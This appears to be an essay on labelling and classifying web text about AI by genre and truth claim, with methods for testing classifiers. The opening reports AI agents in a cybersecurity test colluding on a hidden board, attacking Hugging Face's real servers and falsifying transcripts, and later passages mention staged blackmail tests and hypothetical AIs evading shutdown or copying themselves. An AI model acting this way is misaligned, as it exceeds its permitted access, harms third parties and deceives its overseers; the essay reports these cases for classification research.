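In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the best evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a hidden message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

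The investigation could pass for science fiction. One agent reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Agents gave themselves names, assigned one another work, and recruited others for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that readers would have dismissed the same events as "too on the nose" if someone had posted them as a story on the forum LessWrong. LessWrong hosts both short stories about societies of AI agents and discussion of the investigation, so the domain name doesn't help tell them apart either.

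A description of what someone else is thinking is usually a good sign of fiction, but it fails here because these agents wrote out their reasoning before acting, and the investigators could quote it. As companies publish more of these records, a line like "Not yet, it thought" will become weaker evidence that a passage about an AI is invented.

The investigation covered little outside the week from July 7 to July 13, and OpenAI could remove non-public information. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable" to analyse the transcripts. They also found clear signs that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, mostly in small tests. Many details are therefore uncertain, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Hugging Face's own account both confirm the break-in.

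Later writers changed the tone of the story more than the claim that it happened. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) is an ordinary news report. It spreads the attack over six days, while Wijk and colleagues say it began on July 11 and wound down on July 12, but a wrong detail does not change how a text should be classified. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast tells the same events as the rise and fall of three "secret AI civilizations". Wijk and colleagues write that many agents' runs ended at once, and the essay describes those agents as dying. Its author responds to critics of this language in an addendum, but the essay still presents the events as real.

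Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, also published a personal essay in Planned Obsolescence. Platformer quotes her judgement that the attack went more than halfway towards a complete AI takeover. Her essay therefore makes claims about both an attack that happened and a takeover that may happen. The page label Happened fits the attack, but a program that extracted events from the essay would need to keep the takeover separate.

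### What "would", "could" and "suppose" can show

Language researchers have worked on parts of this problem for years, mostly one sentence at a time. In the CoNLL-2010 shared task, competing teams searched biology papers and Wikipedia articles for sentences that expressed uncertainty. In the biology papers, they also marked which words each hedge, or expression of uncertainty, covered. In "The drone may have failed, and the tower is down", for example, "may" covers the claim that the drone failed but not the claim that the tower is down.

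Researchers who study event factuality look at how committed a source is to the claim that an event happened. In FactBank, a collection of annotated news articles released in 2009, Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky graded events as certain, probable or possible, and recorded whether the source said that they did or didn't happen. They could also mark a source as uncommitted. Each grade applies to a particular source, so in "Hamilton said the drone attacked", Hamilton can be certain while the reporter remains uncommitted.

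This would help with the drone story, though the choice of verb matters. Robinson and Bridgewater introduced the test with "He notes that", which writers usually use for things they accept as true. "He said that" would have attributed the claim to Hamilton without endorsing it.

The usual warning words have other uses too.

| Word | Use that marks an event as unreal or uncertain | Use that doesn't |
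|---|---|---|
| would | "Marlow would lock them out" | "the operator would say yes", a repeated action in Hamilton's account |
| could | "Marlow could copy itself" | "They could not log in", a fact about the past |
| suppose | "Suppose Marlow copies itself" | "it was supposed to target enemy weapons", a duty |
| may | "Marlow may escape" | "Operators may restart the server", a permission |

A model trained on whole sentences can learn most of these differences, but it can't detect a conditional that appears only in an earlier sentence. The Marlow thought experiment has "Suppose" in its first sentence, then switches to plain statements such as "Marlow copies itself". Writers do this because repeating "would" for several pages is tiresome, and readers remember that the events are still hypothetical.

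*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) puts the word "Scenario:" before an account of a surveillance system that behaves well in testing. Then, "in actual deployment, it starts flagging false positives" to avoid being shut down. Without the label, the account could be mistaken for a summary of a real incident, and a search for the word "deployment" would make that mistake more likely.

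Counting cues across a document doesn't solve the problem. If only the first of a scenario's 200 sentences contains a conditional, a program that averages its sentence labels will rate the scenario 99.5% factual. A program that instead marks every document with at least one hedge as speculation will catch the scenario, but it will also mislabel the Hugging Face investigation, which includes the caveat that its timestamps "may have some small error". Careful investigators often hedge because they are trying to get real events right, while the Society's original account of the drone has hardly any hedges.

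Length makes this worse for a classifier with a 512-token limit. A 20,000-token scenario has to be split into 45 pieces of up to 450 tokens, and the sentence that frames it may appear in only one. An engineer can use the other 62 tokens to repeat the title and framing sentence at the start of every piece.

That fix works only if the frame still applies to each piece. In an essay that opens with an imagined escape and then discusses a real one, copying "Suppose" onto every piece would make the real escape look imagined. People therefore need to mark where the frame ends in some of the training pages. For the few pages where this matters most, it may be easier to give the whole document to a general-purpose language model.

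### Rules for labelling

The five cases suggest the following procedure for annotators.

1. **Choose the event.** Label what the AI did or might do, and not the talk, publication or denial that surrounds it.
2. **Look for a frame.** Check the title, introduction, notes and updates as well as the passage itself. Use what you find to choose between Supposed, May happen and Invented. If an update contradicts the article beneath it, follow the update.
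3. **Let one clear frame count.** It applies until the writer leaves the supposition or story, even if every later sentence is a flat statement. A word such as "fictional" may apply only to a company's name, so check what it describes.
4. **Find out who vouches for the event.** If there is no frame and the writer, or a source the writer relies on, presents the event as fact, choose Happened. How well other sources support the claim goes in the evidence field.
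5. **Record who or what was affected.** For events marked Happened, use Real, Staged or Not stated.
6. **Look for the original if the frame may be missing.** If a passage seems to come from a longer document and nobody can find the rest, choose "Cannot tell".

The field for who or what was affected is better than asking only whether the event took place in a test. Both the blackmail and the Hugging Face attack began in tests, but the blackmail could harm only invented people, while the attack reached a real company's servers.

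Here is how the rules apply to the main versions of each case.

| Version | Genre | Truth claim | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account of the drone talk | News report | Happened | Staged |
| Text of the drone tweet, without its screenshot | Narrative | Happened | Not stated |
| Drone article after correction | News report | Supposed | |
| *AI 2027* | Narrative | May happen | |
| Newspaper column about *AI 2027* | Opinion piece | May happen | |
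| Bostrom's paperclip passage | Opinion piece | Supposed | |
| Vice's paperclip paragraph, cut out | Narrative | Supposed | |
| Anthropic's report on the blackmail tests | Informational Description | Happened | Staged |
| Fortune's article on the tests | News report | Happened | Staged |
| "Summit Bridge incident" page | Narrative | Happened | Staged |
| Hugging Face investigation | Informational Description | Happened | Real |
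| "Secret AI civilizations" essay | Narrative and Opinion piece | Happened | Real |

Someone collecting incidents with real victims can filter for Happened and Real to get the last two rows. A person would check the drone tweet. If they filtered by the truth claim alone, the search would also return the staged blackmail and the simulation that nobody ran.

The rules leave some judgement to the annotator. In his correction, Hamilton called the drone story hypothetical but also "a plausible outcome", so one annotator could choose Supposed and another May happen. Supposed fits better because Hamilton used the story to illustrate a danger and did not forecast when or how it would occur. If two annotators can't agree after checking the original, storing both answers would do little harm, since neither label means that the event took place.

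### Whether speculation needs its own class

The case for adding a genre called Speculation is mostly practical. Without it, a classifier puts a scenario in Narrative alongside biographies or mislabels it as fiction. Long scenarios also have features a classifier could learn, such as future dates, stated probabilities and alternative endings. Someone choosing training data may well want to treat a forecast of an AI takeover differently from both a novel and a news report.

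The main objection is that speculation has no common form. *AI 2027* reads like a novel, Bostrom's supposition takes up a few sentences of an essay, and the weapons paper's cases are short paragraphs under a label. Kessler and colleagues require a genre's purpose to show in its form, so speculation fails their definition for much the same reason as persuasion does. A classifier trained on a speculation class would probably learn to recognize long scenarios with dates and miss most other speculation.

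A text's genre shouldn't depend on when it is read, either. The Marlow scenario will have the same form after 2029 as before, and a later reader will need only its publication date to decide whether it makes a truth claim.

If a scheme already has a truth-claim field, a separate speculation genre adds little. An engineer can find every speculative page by selecting the values Supposed and May happen, and can still use genre to separate a speculative column from a speculative story. A single Speculation label would lose that distinction, and it would mix thought experiments about paperclip machines with forecasts that people might want to check later.

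But a class for scenarios and forecasts would be worth having in a scheme that allows only one label per page, such as WebOrganizer's list of formats, as long as its definition covers only pages mainly about a possible future. Essays that contain a thought experiment should stay with the other essays. The class would be small, so its makers would have to seek out examples, including scenarios that are identified as hypothetical only once.

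## Testing the classifier on text about AI

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 web pages, 100 of them about AI, and a classifier labels 75% of all the pages correctly. If it got half of the AI pages wrong instead of a quarter, its overall accuracy would fall only to 74.75%, a drop that would be easy to miss. High overall accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that the classifier works well on AI pages. There are several reasons to expect it to do worse on them, and each would produce a different pattern of errors.

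### Topic learned in place of genre

A classifier can score well by learning which topics usually go with which genres. In 2012, web pages about machines that talked back or refused orders were probably mostly stories. A classifier trained on those pages could learn to treat robots and dialogue as signs of fiction, and then label the transcript of a real safety test as a story.

In *Stable Classification of Text Genres* (2011), Petrenz and Webber measured how much this can harm classification. They trained classifiers on *New York Times* news reports about education, editorials about defence and letters about medicine. They then tested them on one set with the same pairings and another in which each genre covered only the two topics it had lacked in training.

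A classifier that used all of an article's words was among the best on the first test. On the second, it scored below the 33.3% expected from guessing, presumably because it mistook letters about defence for editorials. Another classifier used 13 simple counts, such as average sentence length, and scored 72.9% on the first test and 70.8% on the second. Adding the frequencies of 36 parts of speech raised the first score to 87.1% but the second only to 72.5%. Petrenz and Webber call a complete swap of topics an extreme situation, so accuracy should fall less on a crawl.

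Newer models have the same weakness. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, used software to find 25 topics in web text. For each topic, they trained one classifier on documents about it and another on documents about very different subjects, then tested both on new documents about the topic. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* describes a similar test of language models given only a few examples in the prompt.

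| Model | Examples on the test topic | Examples on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 1,000 training documents per genre | 94.9 | 78.8 |
| RoBERTa, 30 training documents per genre | 77.0 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 |

The RoBERTa figures are F1 scores over six genres, and the other figures are accuracy in choosing between two genres. The prompts didn't define the genres. When the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore the topic and judge by style, structure and purpose, its accuracy rose from 68.8% to 76.0%. These language models are two years old. Current ones may do better, and an engineer can easily run the same comparison on them.

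Performance drops more for some genres than for others. In *Estimating Confidence of Predictions of Individual Classifiers and Their Ensembles*, Lepekhin and Sharoff (2022) used two Russian collections with the same labels, one from mixed sources and one from the blogging site LiveJournal. The table gives F1 scores for XLM-R.

| Genre | Trained and tested on mixed sources | Trained on mixed sources, tested on LiveJournal | Trained and tested on LiveJournal |
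|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Argument | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| News | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Fiction | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The researchers attribute the sharp drop in the promotion score partly to topic, since the mixed collection had no advertisements for websites or internet services. Topic seems to explain less than half of the drop, because even a classifier trained on LiveJournal reached only 0.48 (last column). Promotion is also much rarer on LiveJournal, with 61 of 3,288 test texts, compared with 85 of 483 in the mixed collection.

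The classifier still recognized fiction well when the text was about AI, although the mixed test set had only 23 fiction texts. It did worse on argument, and many pages about AI are arguments.

Topic words may matter less than these drops suggest. Lepekhin and Sharoff (2021), in *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres*, listed the typical keywords of each genre, many of them topical, and replaced them with keywords from other genres. Replacing all of them overturned only 15.5% of XLM-R's correct predictions in English. But a text keeps much of its topic after losing its listed keywords, so this doesn't rule out topic learning. The classifier was also sensitive to small changes unrelated to topic. Changing "this" to "that" in a charity's appeal changed its prediction from Promotion to Argument.

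When a classifier has learned topic instead of genre, its mistakes on pages about AI are mostly factual reports labelled as fiction, and it makes this mistake far more often than on reports about other subjects. To confirm the cause, an engineer can take 50 real reports about AI, replace the AI system in each with a pump or a crane, adjust the details to fit, and classify both versions. If the fiction scores fall after the replacement, the classifier is using the topic.

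### Training pages from 2012

Topics also move between genres over time. Petrenz and Webber found that the links between genre and topic varied substantially across 21 years of the *Times*. CORE's pages come from late 2012, when an "agent" was usually a person and a "jailbreak" usually involved a phone or a prison. A sentence such as "the agent lied to its supervisor", which is now ordinary in a news report, would have been odd in one from that time.

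Newer training data is hard to find. Bournonville, Levy and colleagues note in *Babbar26 main × genre* (2026) that most genre collections are old and that many of their pages can no longer be retrieved. Their own collection is recent, but it sorts pages by layout into classes such as Article and List, so a short story and a news report would both be classed as Article.

The web has also changed. Half of GINCO's Slovenian pages come from a 2014 crawl and half from a 2021 crawl. Kuzman and colleagues set aside 123 texts as unsuitable, for reasons such as machine translation or encoding errors, and report that 89% of them came from the newer crawl.

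An engineer can check whether the classifier is ageing by calculating its score separately for each year of publication. A decline on every subject points to changes in the web or in how people write. If the score falls only on pages about AI, a change in what people write about AI is the more likely cause.

### Too few examples to learn from or test on

A rare genre provides few examples for training the classifier and few for testing it. Laippala and colleagues had 183 short stories and held back a fifth of their pages for each test, including about 37 stories. If a classifier finds 80% of 37 stories, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. They repeated the test 100 times, which steadies the average, but every test drew on the same 183 stories, and probably very few of those are about AI.

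Unstable results are the clearest sign of this problem. Lepekhin and Sharoff trained each classifier ten times from different random starting points. When the training data included 17 legal texts, XLM-R's F1 on legal texts in the other collection was 0.40 ± 0.31. Another sign is a macro F1 well below the micro F1. Henriksson and colleagues consistently found a gap of five to seven points.

### Machine-written pages

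*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. It ranges from 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked.

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector on 186,000 newspaper articles and found signs of AI use in about 9% of them, and in 16% of those on science and technology. At three leading papers, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. A classifier trained on such articles could learn to treat the stylistic patterns of language models as weak evidence that a text is opinion.

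A language model can imitate any genre. If asked for a news report about Marlow, it will supply the city, the date and a spokesman's quotation, even if nothing happened. Machine-written stories can also go unrecognised, as many of GPT-4's did in Piper and Zhou's test.

To find out whether machine-written text is causing errors, an engineer should compare pages that a detector flags with unflagged pages of the same genre and year. Without such matching, the effects of style and genre can be impossible to separate, as in the Russian test data of *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), where every text marked as formal was a science text and every text marked as polished was news.

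Topic can mislead detectors of generated text too. In Roussinov and Sharoff's later work, GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting generated text fell from 82.8% to 65.2% when its examples were on other topics, though detailed instructions to ignore the topic restored it. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) instead describes a manual check, in which people identified whole sites dominated by generated or machine-translated text. Removing those sites leaves any generated pages on the other sites in place.

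### Building the test

A test for AI pages needs a sample of the crawl itself and a matched set that separates topic from genre.

1. **Draw from the crawl.** Find pages about AI with a broad search, take a random sample, and process it exactly as the rest of the crawl.
2. **Sample every predicted class.** A random sample may contain only a handful of stories, so add pages from each label that the classifier assigned.
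3. **Hide the predictions.** Annotators who know the classifier's answer will tend to agree with it.
4. **Separate sites and dates.** Keep each site entirely in training or entirely in testing, since a classifier can learn a publisher's habits. Test on pages newer than the training pages.
5. **Add a matched set.** Collect the same topics in every genre at issue.

Sampling by predicted class makes precision easy to measure, but recall also depends on the stories the classifier missed. Suppose the classifier labels 6,000 of 100,000 AI pages as fiction. Annotators check 300 of those and find 210 stories, which implies 4,200 among the 6,000. They also check 300 of the other 94,000 pages and find three stories, which implies 940 missed. Estimated recall is 4,200/5,140, or 82%. If they had found six stories instead of three, the estimate would be 69%. Annotators should therefore spend most of their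 time on pages the classifier didn't label as fiction, especially those that scored just below the threshold.

Bournonville and colleagues' collection is a good model for choosing sites. Its 1,111 pages come from 1,006 domains, and the ten most common domains account for only 3.1% of the pages.

The matched set extends Petrenz and Webber's design. An engineer could choose three topics, such as an AI resisting shutdown, a bridge collapse and a disease outbreak, and collect 40 pages on each topic in each of four genres (fiction, forecast scenario, news report and opinion), for a total of 480. Every genre covers the same topics equally, so the classifier can't use topic to predict genre. The pages for each combination of topic and genre should come from several sites, and people should write any missing texts, because a language model would add its own stylistic patterns.

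The results belong in a confusion table, which shows how often the classifier mistakes each class for another. These figures are invented and cover 100 pages about AI from each class.

| Actual class | Labelled fiction | Labelled scenario | Labelled news | Labelled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 88 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Scenario | 35 | 52 | 5 | 8 |
| News report | 9 | 1 | 84 | 6 |
| Opinion | 2 | 5 | 13 | 80 |

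The classifier's main problem is that it labels more than a third of scenarios as fiction, which the overall accuracy of 76% doesn't show. If it labelled only 1% of the bridge and disease reports as fiction, the 9% for AI reports would also suggest that it had learned to treat AI as a sign of fiction.

### What rarity does to precision

A balanced test like this one can't show how many of the labels will be right on a crawl, because that depends on how common each class is. If π is the share of pages that are fiction, r is recall, and f is the share of non-fiction wrongly flagged as fiction, then

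precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Take a classifier with a recall of 97% that wrongly flags 3% of non-fiction. Among 10,000 pages, it would give these results:

| Share that is fiction | Stories found | Other pages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,850 | 150 | 97% |
| 5% | 485 | 285 | 63% |
| 1% | 97 | 297 | 25% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. When only 1% of pages are fiction, three out of four pages it labels fiction are something else. To reach 90% precision in that case with the same recall, it could mislabel only about 0.11% of non-fiction pages as fiction.

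Totals are easier to repair than individual labels. Visokay and colleagues correct their estimates for both kinds of detector error using a detailed statistical model. The simplest version of the idea, with q for the share of pages flagged, is

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the last row, the classifier flags 394 pages, so q is 3.94%. The formula gives (0.0394 − 0.03) / (0.97 − 0.03), which is the correct 1%. But if the engineer had estimated f at 3.5% instead of 3%, the answer would be about 0.5%. For a rare class, even the corrected total depends heavily on the measured rate of false flags, and that rate has to be measured on pages about AI.

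### What each mistake costs

Precision and recall treat every wrong page alike, but the harm depends on how an engineer uses the labels.

| Use of the labels | Real incident labelled fiction | Story labelled news |
|---|---|---|
| Removing fiction | The model loses a true report | The story stays in, as it would have without a filter |
| Tagging | A true report carries a fiction tag | An invented event carries a news tag |
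| Counting incidents | The count misses an incident | The count includes an invented one |

When the classifier is used to remove fiction, removing a report of a real incident is usually worse than keeping a story, because real incidents are scarce and one more story among thousands changes little. Someone worried about what models learn from stories of hostile AIs might reasonably disagree. When the classifier is used to tag pages, either mistake gives a page a false tag, which may be worse than no tag.

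A count of incident reports can be close to correct even when it includes fiction. Suppose a collection contains 200 incident reports and 500 stories, and the classifier mislabels 3% of each group as the other. It loses six reports and gains 15 stories, so it counts 209 incidents, 15 of which never happened.

An engineer can use the relative harm of these errors to set a threshold. If wrongly removing a page does ten times as much harm as wrongly keeping one, and *p* is the probability that the page is fiction, removal makes sense only when *p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), or above about 0.91. The classifier's score can be used as *p* only if about 91% of the pages that score 0.91 are fiction. The engineer can check this on the labelled sample.

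Sending uncertain pages to a person would catch only some of the classifier's mistakes. Lepekhin and Sharoff measured confidence by running a classifier ten times with random parts of it switched off and pooling the results. XLM-R's confidence was 0.28 higher on correct predictions than on wrong ones for news, but only 0.13 higher for fiction and 0.12 higher for argument, so many mistakes in those two genres would not look uncertain. Anyone collecting incidents should also check some of the AI pages that the classifier confidently labels as fiction.

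### Judging someone else's classifier

Before relying on published labels or a downloaded model, check the following:

- **Classes:** Is there a separate class for fiction, and where do scenarios go?
- **Score:** What are the precision and recall for the class you need, and how many test pages are they based on?
- **Suspiciously high scores:** If F1 is well above the usual ceiling near 80%, did the makers leave out hybrids or unclear pages?
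- **Age:** When did people write the training and test pages?
- **Sites:** Do any sites appear in both sets?
- **Topic:** Did anyone test it on AI pages in several genres?
- **False flags:** What share of other pages does it wrongly put in your class? Use that figure to recalculate precision for your own crawl.
- **Length:** Does it process whole documents or only their openings?
- **Labels:** Did people label the test pages, or did another model?

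Few classifiers are published with all this information. If the figures for AI pages are missing, it is worth labeling a few hundred such pages from your own crawl before removing anything.
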